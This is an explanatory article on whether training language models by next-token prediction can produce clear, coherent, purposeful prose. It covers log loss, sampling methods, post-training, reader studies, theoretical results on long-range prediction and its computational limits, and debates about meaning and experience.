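# Can training on next-token prediction produce human-level writing?

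## What next-token prediction is and what counts as human-level writing

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The large models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acquire most of their command of language through next-token prediction, in which developers feed the model existing text and adjust it to give a high probability to each next token, or piece of text. To write with such a model, a program takes a likely next token from it, adds that token to the text, and repeats. Researchers and critics have argued since at least 2019 over whether this training can lead to prose as clear, purposeful and coherent as a skilled person's. Much of the argument depends on what the training rewards, what developers do to a model afterwards, and what "as good as a person" means.

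### The training objective

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

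Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty, called the log loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as it nears zero. For example, a model might give the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, each given the tokens before it. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01. The three losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and they add up to 4.6, which is minus ln 0.01. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, lowering the total loss over the tokens is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. The mathematical arguments about whole documents build on this fact. In practice, the training procedure averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch of text, adjusts the model's internal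 numbers slightly to reduce that average, and moves on to the next batch.

A model minimises its average log loss by matching its probabilities to how often people write each continuation, including the unusual ones, rather than by putting all the probability on the most common one. Suppose that after a certain opening, writers continue with "the" 60 per cent of the time and with "a" the other 40 per cent. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher average loss, 0.98, because the large added penalty when the next word is "a" outweighs the small saving when it is "the". No model can average below 0.67, which is the entropy of this choice, a measure of how uncertain the next token is.

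Critics worry that a model trains under different conditions from those in which it writes. During training, it always predicts the next token from the true preceding text. If it gives most of its probability to a wrong token, the procedure records the loss and continues from the right one, a practice called teacher forcing. When the model writes, each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake remains in the text and may make what follows worse. This decline is called error accumulation.

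### From probabilities to prose

Writing one token at a time in this way is called autoregressive generation. It requires a rule for choosing each token, which the model itself does not provide. The simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners do not use this rule with large language models because it produces generic, repetitive text, and the same text on every run. The common claim that a language model "always picks the likeliest word" is therefore wrong about working systems. The usual method is to sample, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "your" follows "So long and thanks for" about 15 times in 100.

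Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how badly text generation goes wrong when a model always picks the likeliest next word. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents. Under this rule, about 74 per cent of the continuations ended in a phrase repeating over and over, compared with 0.3 per cent of human texts. The human text was also much less predictable to the model, with an average log loss of about 2.5 per token, compared with about 0.4 for the likeliest-word text.

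Plain sampling has the opposite problem. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary are each very unlikely, but their combined probability is high enough that sampling occasionally picks one and the sentence stops making sense. In one GPT-2 sample about stranded whales, plain sampling produced an "umidauda migration", apparently referring to a bird that does not exist.

Two techniques steer between these failures. Temperature divides every score by a chosen number before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Numbers below 1 exaggerate the differences between tokens, and numbers above 1 flatten them. Jurafsky and Martin work out the effect for their four-word example:

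| Next token | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Truncation excludes unlikely tokens or, in milder forms, makes them even less likely. A crude version keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, such as the top 40. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, then rescales those probabilities to add up to one. In the example above, a share of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities total 0.92, and excludes "that". The set shrinks to one or two tokens where the continuation is nearly certain and grows to hundreds where many words are plausible. With a share of 0.95, GPT-2's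 continuations ended in loops only 0.36 per cent of the time, close to the human rate, and their average predictability was also close to that of human text.

Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless thought the problem went deeper than the choosing rule. They reasoned that people avoid stating the obvious, so a model that assigns probabilities one word at a time, with no view of the whole text, must lean towards "the lowest common denominator". They thought larger models would probably not fix this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed the likelihood objective itself, arguing that it leads models to give too much probability to repeats and common words. These are early scholarly versions of today's popular argument. The GPT-2 results only partly support them. The same trained model looped constantly under one choosing rule and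 hardly at all under another, so much of the dullness came from the rule. The prediction about larger models was a conjecture that can now be tested, since such models exist.

### The stages of training

A base model has been trained only on next-token prediction, over a large body of text. That text is no longer all written by humans. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, puts the synthetic part of the training data at about 10 trillion tokens. Some of a current base model's writing habits may therefore come from other models' prose.

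Base models are poor at conversation because they continue documents, and in ordinary documents a question is often followed by something other than its answer. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 and typed in a question about who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, the model continued the sentence in the style of a history textbook, with an invented politician "elected to Congress in 1887". GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as Piper admits. A stronger base model would get more of its facts right, but it would still be continuing a document.

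Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes this step as more of the same next-word training, now on curated dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Fine-tuning on a novelist's collected works also keeps the objective and changes only the text, so such experiments bear on what next-token prediction can do, but the starting model matters. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had already been through OpenAI's post-training. Their results show what more next-token training does to a chatbot, not what next-token prediction achieves alone.

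Reward-based training does change the objective. The model writes complete answers, each answer is scored, and training adjusts the model to raise its expected score. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes the earlier stages, which fit the model to fixed targets, from this one, which optimises the model over its own outputs. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests, or from human preferences. In the second case, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and that model does the scoring. There is no true next token in either case. A model that had learned the full range of human writing is now rewarded for whichever part of it the raters like, and comparing models before and after this stage can show how that affects style.

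A chatbot's prose is therefore weak evidence about prediction. If ChatGPT writes a bland paragraph, the cause could be next-token training, the example answers, the raters' preferences, the sampling settings or the hidden instructions that the company places before the user's words. A good paragraph might likewise owe its quality to the reward stage. Sam Kriss, in a magazine essay that Longreads (2025) excerpted, remembers that GPT once had a "strange, brilliant, impressively deadpan sense of humor". That would fit with blandness arriving later, but it is only an anecdote. *K2-Horizon* reports a more informative case. Its smaller models were prone to repetitive loops, which Welleck and colleagues had blamed on the likelihood objective. The developers attributed the loops to extensive training on long tasks, and treated them with a brief round of preference training on the models' own looping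 outputs.

Piper says it is misleading to call a chatbot a next-token predictor. One of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage, and that fine-tuning only shifts the predictions. They are talking about different things. A finished chatbot still outputs a probability for each possible next token, as the reader says, but after reward training those probabilities no longer estimate what a human author would have written next.

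### Standards for human-level writing

People may use any of several standards to judge whether a model writes "like a human". The oldest is that readers cannot tell its text from a person's, which depends almost entirely on the reader. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) gave people non-fiction articles, half of them from commercial chatbots. Readers with little experience of such tools labelled 57 per cent of the machine articles as machine-written, but also about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to chance. The majority vote of five people who used chatbots for writing daily or almost daily misjudged one of the 300 articles. This standard also has little to do with quality, since much human writing is bad and readers could identify a machine's text because it was unusually good.

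A second approach is to have readers choose between two texts, though lay and expert readers can prefer opposite ones. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared short excerpts by writers from graduate creative-writing programmes with excerpts by chatbots, all imitating well-known authors. When the chatbots worked from a prompt alone, experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of cases, while lay judges preferred the chatbot's. In explaining their choices, lay judges wrote about flow, organisation and ease of reading, while experts wrote about voice, the inner life of characters, and how a technical choice served the meaning of the piece.

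Neither the experts nor the lay readers provide a neutral measure of quality. In the related study with Ginsburg, agreement about the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A lay preference is therefore an average over people who barely agree with each other. There were only 28 experts, all living in the United States and nearly all from the same kind of programme. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* (2026), the journalist Max Read argues that because people favour whatever they believe a human wrote, a reader's preference in a blind test may actually be a guess about authorship.

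The hardest standard is a whole book. Excerpts in the two Chakrabarty studies ran to 450 words at most, and the 2025 paper said that a language model could not yet balance plot, theme and quality over thousands of words, though it predicted that this would change. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, similarly objected that the isolated passages in a popular New York Times quiz do not require sustained coherence. Short tests also tend to give the model its subject. According to the forum post *Problems with AI prose*, the newspaper gave Claude Opus 4.5 each human excerpt and asked for its own version. The Chakrabarty studies gave both human and machine writers detailed descriptions of what to write. Such tests measure phrasing much better than they measure the ability to decide what is worth saying.

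Clarity, coherence and purpose need testable definitions. A passage is clear if its intended readers can restate it correctly after one reading, and an experimenter can count the failures. A text is coherent if, even between distant passages, names, facts and the order of events stay consistent, conclusions follow from what came before, and the text returns to the questions it raises. An experimenter can count breaches and see whether they grow more frequent as the text gets longer. Purpose is the hardest of the three to define. A text has a purpose, in a sense readers can check, if they independently name much the same point when asked what the text is for, and if cutting a passage would weaken that point. This definition leaves open whether the program that wrote the text intended anything, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

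### Three questions and two sides

The title question combines three questions. The first is whether a model that matched the probabilities of human text arbitrarily closely would write well, or whether the training objective itself rules that out. The second is how well actual base models write, given that their data and size are finite and they must continue from their own output. The third is how well the chatbots most people have used write, all of which have had further training. Answering one question does not settle the others. Next-token prediction could work in principle but fall short at every model size built so far, and a chatbot could write well because of something other than prediction.

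People who think next-token prediction limits writing quality often argue from probability. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, an earlier essay responding to Kriss, Read reports the popular version of this argument, that language models cannot produce great or truly creative writing because they are forever regurgitating "the most familiar and most probable formulations". Read finds this satisfying and possibly true, but says nobody knows, since no company has seriously tried to build a model that excels at prose. Read cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who holds that no developer will give up performance in mathematics or coding for better writing, because there is more money in those. A commenter under the essay adds that chatbots do not run at zero temperature, so they do not always choose the most likely word. This refutes the literal argument, but a model that samples faithfully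 from what people usually write will still usually write something ordinary, and raising the temperature makes the result odder without making it better.

Others think the argument confuses how a system was trained with what it can do. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares next-token training to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Alexander argues that training a system to predict text can similarly produce whatever internal machinery predicts it best, including something that resembles a model of the world. If he is right, the simplicity of the objective does not prove that the writing must be shallow, but a defender of the method still has to show that the machinery that forms in practice includes what good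 writing requires.

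## Mathematical arguments about predicting whole documents

The argument that next-token prediction could in principle produce any kind of writing starts from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for every probability distribution over documents, no matter how closely page 300 depends on page 1. A program that computed each factor exactly and sampled one token at a time would therefore produce every document, including the good ones, as often as it occurs in the distribution of human writing.

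*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) expresses the exact probability of a token as a ratio of two sums. The numerator is the total probability of all complete documents that begin with the text so far plus that token, and the denominator is the total probability of all complete documents that begin with the text so far. The exact probability of each token therefore takes account of every way the document could end. For example, a word has a low probability if few real documents continue from the text it would create. Holtzman and colleagues' suspicion that a model working word by word has no view of the whole text therefore cannot be true of exact probabilities.

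Training pushes a model towards these exact values. The usual measure of how far it still has to go is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the distribution of real documents and q is the model's, then

D(p‖q) = the average, over documents x drawn from p, of ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Cao and Vempala show that n times the log loss per token equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the documents, where n is the document's length. The entropy depends only on the human text, so any fall in the loss comes from a fall in the divergence. In the earlier example of a choice between "the" and "a", the entropy was 0.67 and the worse model's loss was 0.98, so its divergence was 0.31.

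So the training objective has the right target, but that target is all human writing, including dull memos. To get good writing, a user would have to supply an opening that appears mostly in good documents. The target is also idealised. Only one book begins with the first 199 pages of a given novel, so nobody can count how often writers continue those pages one way or another. The "true" probabilities of the continuations belong to an imagined source, and existing books are treated as a sample from it.

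Small errors in real models matter more in longer texts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, shows that no test can tell two distributions apart with an advantage greater than the square root of half their divergence. Suppose a model's loss exceeds the minimum by 0.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens the divergence is 10, so the bound is the square root of 5, which is uninformative because the advantage can never exceed 1. For the inequality to guarantee an advantage of at most 0.1, the excess loss would have to be at most 0.00002 per token over 1,000 tokens, and at most 0.0000002 over a novel of 100,000 tokens. However, the inequality covers every possible test, including ones that no reader could carry out.

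### A guarantee against limited tests

Cao and Vempala, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, consider the case where the tests are limited too. Their distinguisher is a function that takes the text up to some point and the next k tokens, and outputs 1 if it finds a particular fault and 0 otherwise. The fault might be an unclosed quotation mark, an invalid step in a calculation or a character whose name changes. The distinguisher's advantage, a, is the rate at which it flags the model's k-token continuations minus the rate at which it flags the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. If it flags 12 per cent of the model's 50-token continuations and 2 per cent of the real ones, its advantage is 0.10.

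Any such test can also be used to improve the model. If the test has advantage a on blocks of k tokens, the improved model multiplies the original probability of each flagged block by e⁻ᵃ, then rescales all the block probabilities so that they add up to one. In the example, flagged blocks lose about a tenth of their weight before rescaling. Real text contains fewer flagged blocks than the model's text does, so the change raises the probability of real text on average. The divergence in the example falls by about 0.0095 per block, and a short calculation shows that it always falls by at least a²/2 per block.

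Windows that start at neighbouring tokens overlap, so the method cannot reweight them all at once. Cao and Vempala sort the windows into k groups by starting position, so that windows within a group do not overlap, and reweight the group on which the test does best. A document has about n/k windows in each group. The reweighting is guaranteed to lower the divergence for the whole document by at least a²n/4k, or the loss per token by at least a²/4k.

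In practice nobody knows which tests a given model would fail, but the central step of the proof doesn't require knowing. Suppose a developer finds the network with the lowest possible loss at one size, then the best network at a slightly larger size, and the loss falls by less than ε²/4k, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. If some small test had an advantage greater than ε against the first network, building that test into the network would give a slightly larger network whose loss was lower by more than ε²/4k. But the best network of the larger size did not improve by that much, so no small test has an advantage greater than ε against the first network, including tests that no one has thought of.

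The loss cannot keep falling by that much, because it starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero. A network that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability has a loss of 10.8. With k at 50 and ε at 0.1, at most about 216,000 increases in size can each reduce the loss by that much. Cao and Vempala have the developer pick the starting size at random from a range ten times as long as that maximum, so two sizes are enough with a probability of at least 0.9.

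The resulting network is not especially large. Its size is at most proportional to k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test it must pass. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16, and doubling the window k multiplies it by between four and eight, but the bound does not depend on the document's length. The bound on running time is much larger, because the improved network computes each next-token probability by applying the test to every possible k-token continuation. For an alphabet of two symbols, this bound is τ, the time allowed to the tests, multiplied by a power of k2ᵏ whose exponent is proportional to k/ε². With a window of ten tokens and an ε of 0.1, it is more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ times τ if the constant of proportionality is 1.

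### How far the guarantee reaches

The proof concerns recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size set of numbers forward as their memory. Today's large models are mostly transformers, which use all the earlier tokens at each step and do a fixed amount of computation per token. The step from low loss to passing every test works for any architecture in which adding a test to a network gives another network of the same kind, only slightly larger. Cao and Vempala show how to add a test in this way only for recurrent networks that may run for a very long time between tokens.

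They also assume the developer finds the lowest loss possible at each size, measured on the true distribution of documents. Actual training makes gradual adjustments on a finite sample of text and stops when the budget runs out. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text their procedure would need. The theorem is therefore good evidence that low loss and long-range structure go together, but we can't infer much from it about how much structure any existing model has.

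For a question about writing, the most serious limit is that the definition of advantage covers only windows that follow real text, while a model writing a story must continue from its own text. A model could, for example, make an error in 1 per cent of its 50-token continuations of real text, write nonsense forever after that error, and be otherwise perfect. No test would have an advantage above 0.01 against this model, because real text never contains the error and so the definition doesn't cover what follows it. Yet a novel of 100,000 tokens has 2,000 such windows, and the model's chance of completing them all without an error is about two in a billion.

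Cao and Vempala remark that their result "addresses the issue of accumulated error", since the size of the network does not depend on the length of the document. This is right for windows that follow human text, where the guarantee is as good on page 300 as on page 1, but it does not show that page 300 of a document the model wrote itself will be sound. The theorem does not let us chain the windows together and conclude that the whole document looks real because each window does. A test that caught an early flaw through its later consequences would have to run the model forward to see them, so it would have to be at least as big as the model, and the theorem covers only smaller tests. The guarantee is also weak because it averages over positions. If a model ruined only the last 1 per cent of every document, including the ending, a test would have an advantage of only about 0.01 against it.

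These arguments don't show that errors must accumulate when a program writes token by token, because *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a construction that avoids this. It arranges all possible texts in dictionary order, so that texts with the same opening are adjacent, and keeps a running total of their probabilities. Subtracting one total from another gives the probability of any opening. Dividing the probability of an opening plus one more token by the probability of the opening alone gives the probability of that token. All the next-token probabilities therefore come from a single approximate distribution over complete texts, and generation incurs that distribution's error only once. A method that makes a new approximation at each step can add an error with every token. The single error could still be large. How much ordinary models drift in long text has to be measured,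 and they may learn to recover from mistakes, since human writing also contains mistakes and recoveries. Cao and Vempala themselves cite experiments in which teacher forcing made compounding failures worse.

### The cost of computing the next token

The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist, but not that anyone can compute them in a reasonable time. To produce a line such as "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97", a program can pick two primes, multiply them and print the line. This is easy even when the primes have hundreds of digits. A model that writes from left to right has to print the product first and then work out its factors after the word "are".

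Cao and Vempala prove this under a common assumption in cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can factor the product of two large random primes more than 1 per cent of the time. Any efficient next-token model then fails almost completely on such lines once the numbers are long enough, although an ordinary program can generate them perfectly. The example also explains the enormous running time in their theorem. A small test can detect wrong factors by multiplying them, so the theorem guarantees that some network of moderate size passes the test. To pass, that network has to find the factors, which it does by brute force.

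Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit the factoring observation to a 2023 paper by Wu and extend it to any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A text that gives the output of such a function before the input is hard to write from left to right. This result holds however the developer trains the model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a related 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that some next-token probabilities require more than polynomial computation.

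These results depend on unproven assumptions, some of which look less safe than they did. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of an efficient factoring algorithm as of 25 November. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes an AI-discovered attack on certain lattice problems, which are also candidates for hard-to-reverse functions, but the attack needs a quantum computer. The general limit does not depend on any one candidate, but it would disappear if every efficient function were easy to reverse. As Arnon and colleagues point out, cryptography would then be impossible too.

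### Hidden choices in a story

Novelists make some choices early and reveal them late. For example, a detective novelist might first decide who committed the crime, then write chapters of clues that fit, and name the culprit at the end. A reader, or a model trained on the finished book, gets the clues before the culprit's name.

A model can handle this without choosing a culprit in advance. Suppose that, among all stories with a given opening, the gardener and the cook are equally likely to be guilty. Mud appears on the carpet in 60 per cent of the stories where the gardener did it and 20 per cent of those where the cook did. The model should then mention mud 40 per cent of the time. When mud appears, the probability that the gardener is guilty rises to 75 per cent, and later clues should reflect this. The culprit is settled gradually, and over many stories each combination of clue and culprit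 occurs exactly as often as it would if an author had chosen the culprit first.

This works only if the model weighs all the plans that could lie behind the text, and the number of plans grows quickly. Arnon and colleagues compare a writer that carries k bits of private information from one token to the next with a writer that has only the text so far. The second can imitate the first with roughly 2ᵏ times as much computation. Choosing a culprit from eight suspects takes three bits, so the second writer needs eight times as much computation, which is a trivial increase. A plan that also fixes the motive, the weapon, the timetable and everyone's lies could easily take 40 bits, which would multiply the computation by about a trillion.

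The trillion is a worst case, which applies when the text gives no useful hint of the plan. A detective story contains many hints, because the author wants the solution to seem fair in retrospect, so inferring the culprit from the clues should be far easier than factoring. But the model still has to make this inference, which the original author never had to do. A model that does it badly will plant clues that no single culprit could explain, or accuse someone the clues rule out.

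If everything a language model retains between tokens follows from the prompt and the text so far, it is in the same position as the writer without private information. Such a model cannot pick the gardener as the culprit by a coin toss and store that choice without revealing it in the text, but it can work out the likely culprit again at every token, which would serve as a plan if it reached the same answer each time.

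The model needs much less computation if the plan is written down first. If the text begins with a note that the gardener did it, and why, the model no longer has to infer the culprit, and each clue only has to fit the note. Someone can delete the note before anyone reads the story. In the same way, "83 × 97 = 8051" is easy to write from left to right because the factors come before the product. Arnon and colleagues also study programs that can insert a token anywhere in the text, and prove that, if one-way functions exist, these programs can efficiently produce texts that left-to-right writers without private information cannot. Human authors can also insert text anywhere, for example by adding a muddy boot to chapter 2 after finishing chapter 20.

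A request about the whole text raises a similar difficulty. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that even when a model's next-token probabilities are all quick to compute, it can be hard to find the most probable complete text, or to sample correctly from only the texts that meet some overall condition. One such condition is that a story must end on a particular sentence. Putting that sentence in the prompt helps only to the extent that the model has learned from other texts how a story should lead up to a stated ending.

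### Training on the intermediate steps

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proves that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts that include the intermediate steps, from which even a linear next-token predictor learns to approximate the function. A linear predictor is about the simplest model possible, and scores each candidate token by a weighted sum of the tokens so far.

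Such a model cannot compute even "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, unless it first writes an extra token. That token is 1 when both inputs are 1, which the model can detect with a weighted sum. The model then uses a second weighted sum, the two inputs minus twice the extra token, and answers 1 if the result is at least 1. Any efficient computation can be broken down into a chain of such steps, with the model writing the result of each step as a token and using it in the next.

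The proof also shows how reliable each step must be when a model trained with teacher forcing generates freely. As long as the model makes no mistake, its own output is the true preceding text, so it writes under the same conditions as in training. To keep the probability of any mistake in T steps to at most ε, Malach requires each step to go wrong with a probability of at most ε/T. A chain ten times as long therefore requires an error probability per step one tenth as large, much as in the calculation from Pinsker's inequality.

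The theorem requires training texts that spell out the internal steps of the computation, and the proof obtains these texts from a model that already carries out the computation. Malach uses the term "length complexity" for the number of intermediate tokens a task requires. He acknowledges that collecting such data may be expensive or even impossible. The theorem is also about reaching a correct final answer, which a story does not have.

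Malach's experiments show how much it helps to train on intermediate steps. A network of 775 million parameters, without a transformer's attention mechanism, trained on four-digit multiplications with every step written out and got 96.9 per cent of new ones exactly right. GPT-4, at the time, got 5.3 per cent. A nearly linear model trained on simple children's stories, which contain no such steps, did less well. In one of its stories, a tired girl lies down for a nap and starts to cry. "Then, she heard a noise. It was a nearby tree." An automatic checker found no grammatical errors in 64 per cent of the model's outputs, about the same as for a small transformer, but when GPT-4 scored the plots, the model averaged 5.2 and the transformer 6.9.

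Published prose is more like those stories than like the multiplications. A finished novel contains the results of its author's decisions but rarely the notes, the abandoned drafts or the reasons for cutting a chapter. A model trained only on novels has to infer all of that from the finished text, which is why some developers of book-writing systems add explicit plans to the training data.

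## Arguments about intention, experience and imitation

A published text rarely includes its author's reasons for writing it. Some critics think a system trained only on such texts can never learn to write with a purpose, even if the chain rule lets a next-token predictor represent any probability distribution over text. Others object that the system has no senses, or that it cannot surpass the people it imitates. These are arguments about principle, but they also have implications for the writing itself, and researchers have tested a few of these implications.

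### Purpose

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument about purpose in 2020, with a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and chat through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the islanders talk about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

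Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends by them. The octopus gets only the words, so in their view it could listen forever without learning that link. They attribute any sense in its earlier replies to the islander's interpretation.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to large language models. It described a model as stitching together word sequences according to how such sequences combine in its training text, without reference to meaning, and called it a "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means random). The paper argued that people see a purpose in fluent text because they are used to language that comes from someone who has one.

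The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment can't advise the islander about the bear partly because it has only overheard two castaways making small talk, which rarely involves bears. A large model's training text includes survival manuals, hunting stories and arguments about whether to run, and current chatbots answer the islander's question easily. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot still doesn't mean anything by its advice. Even if that's true, their argument no longer gives a reason to expect the advice to be bad.

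A more general reply is that knowing a writer's purpose makes their writing easier to predict. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a popular example, which the web page *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* transcribes. On the last page of a detective novel, the detective announces who committed the crime. To predict the name, a model has to work out what each character wanted and was able to do.

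The example shows that training can reward understanding, but the reward is small. If a model gives eight suspects equal probability, its loss on the culprit's name is ln 8, or about 2.1, which adds only about 0.00002 per token when averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens. A model could therefore have an almost perfect average loss without solving the mystery, or it could guess the culprit using shortcuts, such as picking the least suspicious character. The incentive to understand a purpose is stronger when that purpose affects every sentence, as a reviewer's wish to complain does.

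Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one list of statements, a third believe a different list, and a third believe both lists, even where they contradict each other. Each article contains ten statements its author believes, with nothing to identify the author. Andreas trained a small recurrent network to predict 10,000 of these articles.

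Of the articles the network generated, 31 per cent fitted the first kind of author, 33 per cent the second and 36 per cent only the third. A model that had learned only which statements are common would have mixed the two lists freely, because the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article 98 per cent of the time. When Andreas set that state to its average for the first kind of author, 89 per cent of the output fitted that kind.

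The network learned to track authors without being told they existed, because doing so lowers the loss. Suppose the two lists are equally long and share no statements. Five statements in a row from the first list are 32 times as likely to come from an author who believes only that list as from one who believes both, because the second author would have to pick from the same list five times by chance. A network that uses this evidence can stop giving probability to statements from the other list.

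Andreas also describes an experiment on real text by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to predict with 92 per cent accuracy whether the reviewer was praising or complaining. When the researchers fixed this unit at an extreme value, the network wrote praise or complaints, depending on the value.

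Wanting to praise a pair of trousers is very different from wanting to show how a marriage fails, and Andreas calls the evidence "narrow slices" of what a person's beliefs and goals involve. The paper opens with a contradiction that no author with consistent memories would write. An OpenAI model of the time wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and then that she always made it for them when they were a child.

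A person usually has something to say before starting to write, but Andreas points out that a model begins with no commitment to any particular beliefs and acquires them by chance as it samples. If it happens to write that rutabagas are sentient, it has to continue as someone who believes this would. When a base model writes without a prompt, the point of the text therefore depends on what it happens to sample in the first few sentences.

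Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay compares next-token training to learning in the brain as well as to evolution. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, so the same distinction between training and ability applies to people. Alexander also cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents its position in the line as a point on a helix in six dimensions, which would be hard to guess from the training objective.

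This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that a model can't have purposes because it was trained to predict, but it doesn't show that any model has them. The comparison is also weaker for purposes than for skills such as arithmetic. A person's brain learns to predict while the person gets hungry, feels pain and wants things from other people, and nothing in next-token training corresponds to that.

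A model may not need purposes of its own to write well. A ghostwriter who doesn't care about pensions can write a speech that persuades pensioners. The ghostwriter gets the speech's purpose from the client, and a model can get one from a prompt.

A prompt for a story about grief leaves open what about grief is worth showing. A writer with something to say decides that, while a model that predicts well will tend to show what stories about grief usually show. So Bender and her colleagues' argument is strongest for fiction and essays, where choosing what to say is much of the work, and weakest for something like a business letter, where the sender has already decided what to say.

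### Experience

Sam Kriss argued in the New York Times Magazine in December 2025 that AI writes badly because it cannot experience the world. In the central passage, which Read quotes, Kriss admires a line from Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* in which a character looks out to sea: "The great plateful of blue water was before her." Kriss says AI could never have written this because no AI has stood in front of a huge view or sat down hungry to a heap of food, so none can understand what the two experiences have in common.

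Kriss thinks chatbots use sensory words because good writers do, but apply them to abstractions because they have no experience to attach them to. For example, a story about grief that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published as a sample of a new model's work describes Thursday as a "liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". In another of Kriss's examples, reproduced in the blog post *Sam Kriss on AI Writing* (2025), an early ChatGPT was asked for an extremely funny episode of *The Simpsons* and wrote a script in which the family tickle one another in turn. Kriss guesses that the model had linked jokes with laughter and laughter with tickling. Newer models no longer do this, Kriss says, but the same kind of association still governs nearly everything they write.

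Taken literally, "never" is wrong, because softmax gives every token some probability and plain sampling could therefore produce any sentence. Kriss must mean that a model is very unlikely to write such a line, or cannot tell it from the many bad lines that are equally unusual. Testing this would require an unpublished image, since large models have probably trained on Woolf's. In The Common Reader's *Is it unliterary to oppose AI?*, the critic Henry Oliver agrees that AI is not currently good at literary writing but says that "never" claims too much. Oliver wants to separate what the technology can do from what its writing means socially.

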